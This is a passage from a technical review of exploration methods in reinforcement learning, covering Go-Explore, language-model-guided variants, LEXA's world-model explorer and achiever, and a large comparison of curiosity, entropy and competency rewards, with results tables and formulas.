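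After returning to a cell, the agent can explore by setting itself further goals instead of acting randomly. It usually picks a cell from the archive, and otherwise one next to its current position, which it may never have visited. To compare the two ways of exploring, Ecoffet and colleagues had the agent choose between them with equal probability each time it returned. On both games, exploring with the policy found more than four times as many new cells over the whole of training as random actions did. There was almost no difference at first, and the advantage grew as the policy improved. An agent that has learned to get past one obstacle can reuse the skill elsewhere, instead of having to get past each new one by luck with random actions.

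This is some of the best evidence in the Go-Explore work that practising self-chosen goals helps an agent explore. But it depends on the designers' features, because choosing a neighbouring cell requires a map-like grid.

To test this version, the researchers gave the trained policy the goal of returning to the highest-scoring cell in its archive and recorded the game score. The 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge therefore measure how well the agent reached a goal it was given and had already practised.

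### Better rules for choosing where to return

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly used Go-Explore as a framework and added new rules for selecting states. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) had pointed out that the original Go-Explore had no general selection rule and relied on task-specific visit counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes one alternative, in which a learned world model predicts where the agent would end up if it travelled to a goal and then explored. The agent picks the goal with the best predicted result.

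*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a single term to Go-Explore's selection rule. When visited cells surround an unvisited region, the cells on its edge get extra weight. This extra weight shrinks with each failed attempt to enter the region. In 189 simulated worlds with chambers and mazes, TopoExplore found the goal in 167, while ordinary Go-Explore found it in 152. The score did not improve on Montezuma's Revenge, where TopoExplore still used hand-designed features, because the agent seldom surrounds a room before entering it.

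Carlson also tested whether exploration data can teach a different agent, which is more directly relevant to goals set by other people. A version of the explorer that walked to each target, without using saved states, recorded searches of simulated homes. A navigation model trained on these searches found objects in new homes 18% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained on the shortest paths to the objects. A shortest path leads straight to an object that the model can't yet see, so it contains no examples of searching. A model trained on data from a simpler explorer, which always walked to the nearest unexplored area, found objects 15% of the time. For kinds of object that were absent from training, neither explorer's data gave a clear improvement over shortest paths.

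*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a related method that needs no training. It was built for a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent keeps a map of the states it has seen and heads for the nearest one with an untested action. The only reward is for completing a level, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. With 4,000 actions per game, the agent solved 19 of 52 levels, compared with 9 for random actions, and longer runs solved a median of 30. The designers supplied rules for which parts of the screen looked worth clicking, and the method works only if the same action always has the same effect.

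### Language models that choose the state

In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 to make all three of Go-Explore's main decisions. The model picks the state to return to, chooses each action from there and judges which new states are interesting enough to keep. Lu and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's decisions one at a time. The table gives success rates on an arithmetic puzzle, a grid world in which the agent must put one object next to another, and a text-based cooking game.

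| Version | Arithmetic | Grid world | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three replaced | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing actions well mattered most in every game. Choosing which state to return to also mattered a lot in the grid world. In the cooking game, the difference it made could be due to chance, since there were only 25 trials per version. Classic Go-Explore did badly in the same tests, but it had only 150 steps in the arithmetic puzzle and 250 in the grid world, while the original experiments used up to billions of steps.

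With a language model, designers don't need to write rules about keys and rooms, but the external goal now guides exploration from the first step. The prompt describes the environment, and the model must pick states likely to lead to "a solution or more novel states" and judge whether a new state is relevant to the task. The results therefore measure how well the model searches for a known goal.

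In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) tied the search even more closely to the score. Their system, GLoW, keeps the highest-scoring attempts at a text adventure and uses a language model to analyze them and identify the states with the most potential. With 1,000 steps per game, GLoW scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore on seven of ten games and tied on one. On Zork1, GLoW averaged 73 points and Intelligent Go-Explore averaged 44. XTX, an earlier method related to Go-Explore that learns by imitation and reinforcement, scored 103 on that game but needed 800,000 steps.

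Other systems differ in how much the task guides exploration. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends an agent to the edge of the states it knows and then has it pursue the main task from there. In *AutoContext* (2025), a language model looks for gaps in a document about the environment and returns to a state from which a few actions could fill them. AutoContext comes closer to seeking information for its own sake, although the prompt fixes the document's format and so determines what counts as a gap.

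*State2State* (2026) deliberately returns to random exploration, collecting states through random actions and then training language-model agents to reach them. A language model might explore more purposefully, but it costs more to run, and its judgements of what people find interesting may steer the search towards states that resemble human tasks. That could be a disadvantage because the method is meant to prepare agents for a wider range of states than human tasks would cover.

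## LEXA: one policy to discover goals and another to reach them

Go-Explore's strongest results depended on saved states and hand-designed cells. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent that needs neither and learns from camera images. LEXA trains two policies. The *explorer* looks for unfamiliar situations, and the *achiever* practises reaching situations that the agent has already found. In the zero-shot test, the agent is given an image of a goal, such as an open cabinet, and must reach it without further training.

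### A world model for both policies

Both policies learn inside one world model. An encoder turns each camera image into a short code. A second network combines this code with the previous state and action to compute the current *model state*, a list of numbers that holds a description of the situation and some information from earlier images. A third network predicts the next model state before the next image arrives. A decoder turns model states back into images, which forces the states to retain visible details.

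By chaining the third network's predictions, the agent can imagine where a policy would lead. It imagines model states and not images, which saves a lot of computation. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Train the world model on all stored experience.
2. Train the explorer in imagination to reach states that the model is uncertain about.
3. Train the achiever in imagination to reach images drawn from stored experience.
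4. Run the explorer in the environment and store what happens.
5. Run the achiever in the environment on a stored image, and store that too.

The agent divides its time in the environment equally between the last two steps. The achiever practises there because the world model makes mistakes, and real attempts help to correct them.

### Exploring where predictors disagree

The explorer works like Plan2Explore. Alongside the world model, LEXA trains several small networks to predict the next model state. They start with different random weights, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as data accumulates. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed using this disagreement as a reward. In LEXA, the reward is

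$$r^e_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \operatorname{Var}_k \left[ f(s_t, \theta_k) \right]_n,$$

where $f(s_t, \theta_k)$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $N$ is how many numbers make up a model state. The formula takes the variance across the networks for each number, then averages.

Suppose three networks predict how far a drawer will open after a tug. For a familiar drawer they predict 4, 5 and 6 centimetres, a variance of 1. For a new drawer they predict 0, 5 and 10, a variance of 25, so the explorer goes to the new drawer.

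Now suppose a faulty drawer opens by either 0 or 10 centimetres, at random. With enough data, every network predicts the average, 5. Each prediction is wrong by 5 centimetres, but the networks agree, so the reward is zero. A reward for prediction error would keep the agent tugging at this drawer indefinitely.

### Why disagreement approximates information gain

Sekar and colleagues derived the disagreement reward from information gain. Let $w$ be the unknown parameters of the correct predictor and $h$ the features of the next image. The expected information gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

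$$I(h; w \mid s, a) = H(h \mid s, a) - H(h \mid w, s, a),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the correct predictor, such as the randomness of the faulty drawer. The difference is the part that learning can remove.

The derivation treats each network in the ensemble as a candidate for the correct predictor. Each network predicts a bell curve with the same fixed width, so the second term is constant and the agent only has to maximise the first. The first term grows as the centres of the bell curves move apart, but it has no convenient formula, so Sekar and colleagues used the variance of the centres instead.

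The variance is a reasonable guide to where the agent should look, but it doesn't measure an amount of information. With five networks, as in Plan2Explore, finding out which one is correct can yield at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, while the variance grows without limit as the predictions move apart.

Imagination also lets the explorer seek out states it has never visited. Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. In a zero-shot test that rewarded a simulated cheetah for running, Plan2Explore scored 784 out of 1,000 and the one-step version scored 9.

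Across 20 such tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points, compared with 342 for data from random actions, 489 for a reward for prediction error, and 695 for an agent trained on each task's own reward. Random actions beat Plan2Explore on four tasks: balancing a pole and three that involve turning an object with a finger. On the hardest finger task, random actions scored 464 and Plan2Explore scored 271.

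### Practising goals in imagination

The achiever is a policy conditioned on a goal image. LEXA draws the starting point and goal for each imagined attempt from the same batch of stored episodes, which gives a mix of easy and hard goals. IMAGINE and the goal exploration processes reused old attempts by scoring them against new goals, whereas LEXA can imagine a new attempt at any goal, starting from any stored situation.

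LEXA picks practice goals at random from images the agent has already seen, without using learning progress, so the explorer strongly influences what the achiever learns. During a test, only the achiever acts. The search for uncertain states ends when someone supplies a goal, so LEXA shows no information drive.

The designers gave LEXA no list of objects, but they chose the camera view, the starting positions and how to measure closeness to a goal.

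### Two ways to measure closeness

The simpler measure is *cosine distance*, which compares the current model state $s_t$ with the model state of the goal image $s_g$. LEXA scales both to length 1 and uses the reward

$$r^g_t = \sum_i \bar{s}_{t,i} \, \bar{s}_{g,i},$$

where the bars mark the scaled states. The reward is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and lower the more they differ.

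The other measure, *temporal distance*, is the time it takes to get from one image to another. LEXA trains a network $d$ on the achiever's imagined attempts so that

$$d(\hat{e}_t, \hat{e}_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H},$$

where $\hat{e}_t$ and $\hat{e}_{t+k}$ are the codes of two images $k$ steps apart and $H$ is the length of an imagined attempt. If $H$ is 15, two images 3 steps apart should have a distance of 0.2. The achiever's reward is $-d$. Pairs from a single attempt are never very far apart, so LEXA also trains the network on some pairs from different attempts, which it labels with the maximum distance of 1.

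For example, suppose a goal image shows an open drawer with the robot arm on the left. In situation A, the arm is on the left but the drawer is closed. In situation B, the drawer is open but the arm is on the right. Cosine distance may favour A, because the arm fills much of the picture and makes A look more like the goal. Temporal distance favours B, because the robot can move its arm across in a few steps, while opening the drawer might take 40.

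If the goal is a body pose, most of the pixels that matter show the robot, which the agent controls directly. Similarity to the goal image is then a good sign that the robot is close to the goal, and the agent doesn't have to learn a distance from scratch.

### Results on the goal-image benchmark

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA in four simulated environments. RoboKitchen has a robot arm and six objects for it to operate, including a kettle, a microwave and a light switch. RoboBins has an arm, two bins and two blocks. In the other two, known together as RoboYoga, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot have to adopt poses such as lying down or balancing. The paper describes the benchmark as having 40 goals, although its counts for the four environments add up to 44.

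The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over goals. In the kitchen, the robot had to put the right objects in place without disturbing any others.

| Method | Kitchen | RoboBins | Quadruped | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, temporal distance | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, cosine distance | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| DDL | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| SkewFit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
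| DIAYN | 0.0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GCSL | 0.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |

DDL also learns a temporal distance but has no separate explorer. SkewFit draws its goals from a model of the images it has seen. DIAYN learns skills that are easy to tell apart, and GCSL imitates actions that previously led to a goal.

Temporal distance did better than cosine distance in the two environments with objects and worse in the two without them. Its advantage was bigger in the kitchen than in RoboBins because the kitchen has more objects, some of which, such as the light switch, take up very little of the image. In RoboBins, temporal distance helped most on tasks that involved both blocks.

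LEXA was the first agent to have real success in this kitchen, and it sometimes moved three objects to match one image. Averaged over the four environments, it succeeds 44% of the time with temporal distance and 45% with cosine distance. Choosing the better distance for each environment raises the average to 59%, but someone has to know in advance whether the later goals will concern objects or the robot's body.

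*Dr. Strategy* (2024) reran LEXA's original code in the kitchen and got success rates similar to those first reported. In a maze of nine rooms, though, LEXA's success rate was very low.

### How much the explorer contributes

In RoboBins, Mendonca and colleagues also trained LEXA without its separate explorer. The agent failed to discover the more complex tasks, and its success rate fell on most goals. While exploring, the full LEXA agent happened to complete test tasks with several objects much more often than SkewFit, which explores by trying to reach goals similar to what it has already seen.

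But good exploration was not enough. When Mendonca and colleagues gave DIAYN and GCSL the same explorer as LEXA, DIAYN still succeeded on only 14% of RoboBins attempts and GCSL on only 8%.

The published ablations show that seeking disagreement works better than only practising familiar goals. They don't include an explorer that acts at random, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from just spending half the time on something other than familiar goals. Plan2Explore partly addresses this question by comparing its method with random actions, though it used tasks with rewards.

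### Goal images in place of rewards

Mendonca and colleagues also compared LEXA with Plan2Explore on seven of Plan2Explore's 20 tasks. Plan2Explore had received each task's reward function, while LEXA received a goal image that the researchers had made to match the reward, such as a picture of the walker standing up. Both agents were scored on the reward. In the table, the figures for random exploration come from Sekar and colleagues, and the last column shows DrQ-v2, an agent that trained on the reward throughout.

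| Task | LEXA | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 957 | 331 | 302 | 968 |
| Reacher Hard | 937 | 66 | 4 | 970 |
| Cartpole Balance, sparse reward | 996 | 860 | 764 | 983 |
| Cup Catch | 969 | 962 | 660 | 909 |
| Hopper Stand | 840 | 841 | 181 | 957 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 788 | 792 | 17 | 837 |
| Cartpole Balance | 886 | 950 | 963 | 989 |

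LEXA scored much higher than Plan2Explore on three tasks, lower on one, and about the same on the other three. The two largest gaps are less impressive than they look. On Walker Stand, Plan2Explore barely beat random exploration, yet it scored 911 on Walker Walk, which also requires the robot to stay upright. It had evidently explored enough to learn how to stand, so its low score on Walker Stand probably came from a problem in policy training.

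The two agents also used different versions of Dreamer, the algorithm that trains policies in imagination. LEXA used the settings of a newer version. Plan2Explore's version scored only 656 on Walker Stand and 438 on Reacher Hard even when it trained on the rewards, so some of LEXA's lead may have come from better training methods.

The goal images also helped. A person had already worked out which state would earn the reward and shown it to LEXA, while Plan2Explore had to learn this from the rewards. In Reacher Hard, an arm must touch a small target, so few of the stored states would have earned any reward.

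LEXA's scores come from a single training run per task, stopped before its scheduled finish, while Plan2Explore's are averages over three runs at a fixed point. If the researchers chose LEXA's stopping point by looking at test scores, that would have favoured LEXA. Mendonca and colleagues themselves warn against using these results for rigorous comparisons.

### Rewards that an image cannot express

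All seven tasks reward the robot for reaching a state and staying there. Seven of the 13 tasks left out of the comparison reward movement, including Walker Run, Cheetah Run and Finger Spin. Sekar and colleagues' task of running backward shows why a goal image would not work for these. Its reward is

$$r = \max\left(0, \min\left(\frac{v_b}{10}, 1\right)\right),$$

where $v_b$ is the backward speed in metres per second. A picture of the cheetah in mid-stride could look the same at 0, 5 or 10 metres per second, for which the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. An achiever that copied the picture perfectly could freeze in that pose and earn nothing.

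An image also can't show what should happen on the way to the goal, such as using little energy or never touching a hot burner. Like a goal space of object positions, it can't express IMAGINE's goal "grow any plant".

But a goal image includes details the person may not care about. A picture of an open cabinet also specifies where the kettle and the robot's arm should be. Someone also has to stage the finished scene to take the picture, which is easy in a simulator but could mean doing the whole job by hand in a real kitchen. Mendonca and colleagues suggested natural language as an easier way to specify goals.

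### Choosing better practice goals

*Planning Goals for Exploration* kept most of LEXA but replaced its random choice of practice goals. The new method, PEG, picks the goal $g$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_T \sim \pi^G(g)} \left[ V^E(s_T) \right],$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the achiever ends up when it tries to reach $g$, and $V^E$ is the total disagreement reward that the explorer can expect from there. PEG tries out candidate goals in the world model, attempts the best one for half an episode, and then explores for the other half.

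The agent can benefit from goals it won't reach, because what matters is where the attempt leads. In a maze, PEG sometimes chose positions inside a wall because heading for them took the robot somewhere useful. When a simulated arm had to stack three blocks, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time, while LEXA and the other methods stayed close to 0%. These agents received the coordinates of the gripper and blocks, so the result doesn't show that PEG could do the same from images.

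LEXA also did worse in PEG's experiments than an agent that only ran the explorer. Practising random goals took up half of LEXA's time in the environment without improving exploration or training. The original RoboBins ablation had already shown that the explorer was necessary.

### Better measures of distance

Bae, Park and Lee (2024) objected in *TLDR* that LEXA's temporal distance measures how many steps the current achiever takes to reach a goal, not how many the shortest route takes. If the achiever takes 50 steps to reach a goal that is 10 steps away, it learns from a misleading distance. Mendonca and colleagues had expected this error to shrink as the achiever improved.

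TLDR directly estimates the shortest time between two states. It gives each state a position in an abstract space and pushes random pairs of states apart, while keeping states that are one step apart within a distance of 1. Two states joined by a ten-step route can therefore be at most 10 apart. TLDR uses this distance to choose goals, to explore and to reach goals. In two large mazes, it was the only method tested that could reach a wide variety of goals. But in a kitchen environment with camera images, it had low success rates when given goals, even though it had interacted with all six objects during training.

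*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives further support to temporal distance. Many recent systems plan actions in a world model by minimising the straight-line distance between the predicted state and the goal state. The paper tested this in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. The planner reached 26% of distant goals with squared straight-line distance and 98% with a learned temporal distance. For positions equally far apart in space, a wall between them made the temporal distance 24% greater on average but the squared distance 4% smaller, so the squared distance slightly favoured going the wrong way.

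*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) explains that the failure occurs because an agent may have to move away from a distant goal before it can reach it. Cosine distance doesn't seem to solve this, since *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that it worked over the same range as squared distance for four of five image encoders. Planning towards distant goals sometimes failed even with perfect predictions, so a more accurate world model would not be enough. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) substantially improved long-range planning by adding a temporal distance network with only 1.6% as many parameters as the world model. These studies test planning towards a given goal, not self-directed exploration.

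### Another reward for the explorer

Ensemble disagreement is still in use. For example, *InDRiVE* (2025) used it to train a world model for driving without rewards. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, proposed an alternative called C-TeC, which needs neither an ensemble nor a world model. It trains two encoders, $\phi$ and $\psi$, to recognise which later state really followed a given state and action. The reward is

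$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_t, a_t) - \psi(s_f) \rVert,$$

where $s_f$ is a later state from the same episode. The reward is high when the future is distant or hard to predict from the present. Pure noise gives no clue about which state followed which, so the encoders learn to ignore it, and random television static did not distract the agent in a test.

Disagreement fades to zero as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, while C-TeC's reward does not. C-TeC could therefore keep an agent exploring for longer, but a high C-TeC reward does not prove that the agent has anything left to learn.

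In two mazes and a task with a robot arm, C-TeC reached more distinct states than three older exploration rewards. A simulated humanoid learned to escape a maze by jumping over the wall. Compared with ETD, a closely related method, C-TeC did better in the humanoid maze and the survival game Crafter, about the same in an ant maze, and worse with the arm. C-TeC only explores, and these tests measured what it discovered, not whether it could reach goals that people chose. Wide coverage may not prepare agents better for later tasks. In a comparison that also reuses LEXA's kitchen, Keller and colleagues found that disagreement helped agents adapt to such tasks far more than their version of C-TeC did.

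## Which exploration rewards prepare an agent best: from Atari scores to a comparison of 24 objectives

LEXA's explorer earns its reward where several predictors disagree, one of dozens of exploration rewards that researchers have proposed. A fair comparison requires running them on the same tasks with the same learning algorithm, and it was several years before the field did this. The first large study, in 2018, took the simpler approach of measuring how many points a curious agent scores in a video game without receiving the score as a reward.

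### Playing video games without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The only reward was the agent's error in predicting what its last action would do:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the screen image, $a_t$ is the action, $\phi$ reduces an image to a short list of features and $f$ predicts the next features. The researchers recorded the game's score to evaluate the agents but never gave it to them.

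They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, the kind of hint that Touati and colleagues later warned about. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and earned them little reward.

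Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. Curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% of the Atari games when they used features from a network with fixed random weights, and in 75% when they used features learned by working out which action connects two frames. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

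An agent that seeks prediction errors can score points as a by-product. In Breakout, every hit removes a brick and leaves a less familiar pattern, so looking for new patterns also raises the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because designers build games that show players something new as they succeed. Curiosity works poorly when novelty doesn't bring points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. In Pong, the agent learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points, and when curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

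These scores are weak evidence about how well exploration prepares agents for later tasks, because random play is easy to beat and the agents never faced a new task. In the closest test, agents explored one Mario level and then moved to another, where their reward was still curiosity. They explored the second level faster than agents that started there, although the benefit was smaller when the new level was set at night and so had different colours.

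### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward from random outcomes, as with the faulty drawer in the last section. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a thought experiment in which an agent never stops watching a television that shows random channels.

Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects curious agents in a maze of nine rooms, with an external reward for reaching the last room. Without the television, agents given only this reward never reached the last room, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became much slower, though some agents still learned to reach the last room consistently. The external reward could draw these agents away from the television, but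 a purely curious agent would not have that reward.

Events that aren't truly random can also cause this problem. The error persists if the agent's network is too weak to learn a pattern or if the agent can't see what causes an event. LEXA's disagreement reward largely avoids the problem when outcomes are truly random.

### Harder games and a shared benchmark

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) kept prediction error as the reward but improved the features. Its agent predicts, several steps ahead, the features that a slowly updated copy of its own network will compute. With no external reward, the agent visited more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average. The best published result for Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, was 17 rooms.

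Guo and colleagues also ran the agent without external reward on ten Atari games that are hard to explore. It beat the average human on three: Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. On Venture it scored 101 points, compared with 1,188 for the average human. The agent's scores are its best at any time during training, so choosing when to stop required looking at the game's score. Guo and colleagues also let the curiosity reward stop when a game ended, which gave the agent a reason to stay alive that Burda and colleagues had removed.

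The same agent did much worse on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world, where it had to handle objects in a precise order to reach an apple. With curiosity alone, it earned almost no reward on most of them. When the researchers added the external reward, it did well on five of the eight. This fits the explanation about game design. Atari games often scatter points along the way, while these tasks give one reward at the end of a particular sequence, and that sequence is no more novel than many useless ones.

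Laskin and colleagues shifted attention from the curious agent's score to how well it learned later tasks. Their 2021 benchmark, URLB, described in the first section, tested eight exploration rewards with the same learning algorithm. After 100,000 steps on each task, the best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an agent that trained on the task for 2 million steps. When agents could read their joint positions directly, starting from random weights worked about as well as most of the methods. No reward did best with both joint positions and camera images.

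More exploration often didn't help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, each covering one group of methods on one body, later performance stayed flat or fell as the self-directed phase grew longer. The reason is hard to identify because agents in URLB carry over the policy they explored with. A poor result could mean that the agent had explored the wrong things or that its policy was hard to adapt.

### Three families of reward

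Keller and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, with 24 exploration rewards from three families.

Nine of the rewards are curiosity rewards, which score an experience by how it relates to the agent's predictions. They include prediction error, RND, ensemble disagreement and progress in prediction.

The four entropy rewards instead encourage the agent to spread its visits over as many different states as possible. A typical one measures how far a new state is from the nearest states in memory. An agent still earns this reward for walking to the end of a corridor it rarely visits, even if it can predict perfectly what is there.

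The other eleven are competency rewards, which value the agent's control over what happens. In DIAYN, one of the methods that LEXA outperformed, the agent draws a random skill number $z$, acts according to it, and earns

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that a classifier gives it after seeing the state $s$. Keller and colleagues used 50 equally likely skills, so $p(z) = 0.02$. If the classifier has no idea which skill the agent is using, $q$ is also 0.02 and the reward is zero. If the classifier is 50% sure of the right skill, the reward is $\log 25 \approx 3.2$. The agent therefore learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Other competency rewards favour states from which different actions lead to different outcomes.

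DIAYN is the closest of these examples to an autotelic agent. Sampling a skill is like choosing a goal, and the classifier measures success. But the skills are only numbers, and a person who wants the drawer open can't tell which number to ask for.

### One agent for every reward

Keller and colleagues used every reward to train the same kind of agent, based on DreamerV3, a newer version of the algorithm behind LEXA. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains policies on imagined sequences of 15 steps. They calculated the exploration reward from the state of the world model but blocked it from changing the model directly, so it could affect the model only through the experience the agent collected.

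They also varied the world model. The standard DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing the agent's observations. NE-Dreamer learns by predicting a short code for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer learns by matching its internal state to the code for the current observation. The table lists the main environments.

| Environment | Steps of exploration | Steps of practice in the few-shot test |
|---|---|---|
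| 25 body-control tasks, joint sensors | 1 million | none |
| Two-legged walker, joint sensors or images | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Craftax, images | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Simulated kitchen with a robot arm | 1 million | none |

The walker explored in the environment for the standing task, and the researchers then tested it on standing, walking and running to see whether a single world model can support several tasks. The kitchen, from LEXA's benchmark, served the same purpose. Craftax rewards achievements, some of which depend on earlier ones. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent has to find the materials and learn how to combine them.

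### What the agent knows in the zero-shot test

The agents in the zero-shot test did have access to the task reward. While they explored, the environment could label each step with its task reward. A separate network learned to predict these rewards, and a task policy trained on the predictions inside the world model. Neither affected the world model or the exploration policy. At test time, the task policy took over without having practised in the real environment.

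If a curious agent in Craftax gathers wood while exploring, that event is labeled with its reward, and the task policy can learn to repeat it. If the agent never makes a stone pickaxe, the policy has no label from which to learn the reward for making one. A high score therefore means that the agent found the rewarded events while exploring and that its world model learned enough about them to reproduce them. It doesn't show that the agent could perform the task without reward labels.

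This is the looser sense of "zero-shot", which Sekar and colleagues also used for Plan2Explore.

The exploration policy did receive another kind of information about the task, which was when episodes end. The world model learns to predict when an episode will end, and the agent counts no reward after that point. In Craftax, death ends the episode, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive, and a longer life gives it more time for achievements. Some of its advantage over random actions could therefore come from learning to survive. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal to avoid giving their agents this incentive.

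### Near-perfect body control, half marks in Craftax

On the 25 body-control tasks, many exploration rewards produced agents that scored as high as agents trained on the tasks, and ensemble disagreement was among the best of these rewards. In Craftax, the best agent scored only 51% as high as a task-trained agent. Many of the entropy and competency rewards beat random exploration on body control but not in Craftax. Plain prediction error, the simplest of the curiosity rewards, did very well in Craftax.

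Camera images alone don't explain the gap, because curious agents also did well when the walker learned from images. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the environment. A simulated body obeys the same physics wherever it goes, so what the agent learns while falling over also helps it predict walking. Craftax lacks this regularity. Its rewards depend on long chains of steps, and an agent that misses an early step collects no data about the later ones.

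In the kitchen, success depended heavily on the object. With RND, the robot opened the microwave every time. None of the 24 rewards led to any success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL did with the bottom burner, at 20%. Proto-RL is an entropy reward that groups similar states and favours the rarer ones. So even an agent that explores well can miss things its owner cares about.

### Faster learning with practice

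For the few-shot test, Keller and colleagues reset the task policy and the reward predictor, trained new ones for 5,000 updates in imagination, then let the agent practise.

Never Give Up (NGU), a curiosity reward, produced the best result in Craftax. The curious agent from the first section used this reward. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed 6.22 times as many steps to catch up.

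For a single task, the 5 million steps of exploration exceed this saving. But if exploration saved as many steps on a second task in the same world, the two tasks together would take 6 million steps with exploration and 6.22 million without. Keller and colleagues tested only one reward function in Craftax, so they couldn't check whether the saving repeats.

The ratio of 6.22 is only approximate because the curious agent always took its highest-rated action during evaluation, while the other agent's learning curve came from a policy that sometimes chose lower-rated actions. The comparison of scores at 500,000 steps doesn't have this problem.

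NGU multiplies two kinds of novelty:

$$r = r_{\text{episode}} \times r_{\text{lifetime}}.$$

The first factor, episode novelty, is high when a state differs from other recent states. The second, lifetime novelty, comes from RND and is high when the agent has rarely seen anything similar in its lifetime. Suppose an agent walks into a cave it has never seen, with an episode novelty of 0.8 and a lifetime novelty of 4. The reward is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the agent stands still, the episode novelty might drop to 0.1 and the reward to 0.4, so the agent moves on. When it returns in a later episode, the episode novelty is high again, but the lifetime novelty has fallen a little.

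Keller and colleagues suspect that this short-term memory helps in Craftax, where the agent has to connect events that are far apart. This is doubtful in their set-up, because the exploration policy learns from imagined sequences of at most 15 steps, and NGU can compare a state only with earlier states in the same sequence. The memory is long enough to discourage standing still or walking in circles, but too short to retain a resource seen several minutes ago.

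### Why no reward wins everywhere

The exploration rewards rank differently when their results are averaged over nine settings than they do on Craftax alone. The settings are the walker with joint sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three types of world model. The table shows the average few-shot gain over an agent that started from scratch, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score.

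| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | 25.8% |
| NGU | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| MAX | Curiosity | 18.0% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| CIG | Curiosity | 10.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | 0.8% |
| Variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

More elaborate formulas often did no better than simple ones. MAX and CIG estimate information gain in more complicated ways than ensemble disagreement does, yet neither beat it. Plain prediction error on the world model's own state did better than ICM and C-TeC, which learn features specifically for calculating the reward. Such features may be unnecessary once the agent has a good world model. However, most methods had to be adapted to fit the common agent, so a low score may reflect the adaptation rather than the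 original idea.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall, although an entropy reward tops this table. They ranked the families by the best four rewards in each. This favored curiosity over entropy, because curiosity had nine rewards to choose from while entropy had only four, so the weak variant of APT counted against it. Competency had eleven candidates and still came last, so the number of candidates can't explain its poor results.

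The tests also put competency rewards at a disadvantage. An agent like DIAYN mainly produces a set of skills, but Keller and colleagues gave the task policy only the experience that the agent had collected while learning them. The low ranking is good evidence that practising distinguishable skills is an inefficient way to collect data, but it does not show whether the skills themselves would help with later tasks. The researchers leave that question to future work.

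The best choice also changed with what the agent could observe. Competency rewards did much worse when the walker learned from images, perhaps because it is hard to estimate how actions relate to outcomes from thousands of pixels. R2-Dreamer worked well with joint sensors, while curiosity and entropy rewards worked particularly well with the standard DreamerV3 on images. In Craftax, competency rewards did better with the two models that don't reconstruct the image. The reward is calculated from the world model's state, so changing the model also changes what counts as surprising or rare, and an exploration reward that works with one model may fail with another.

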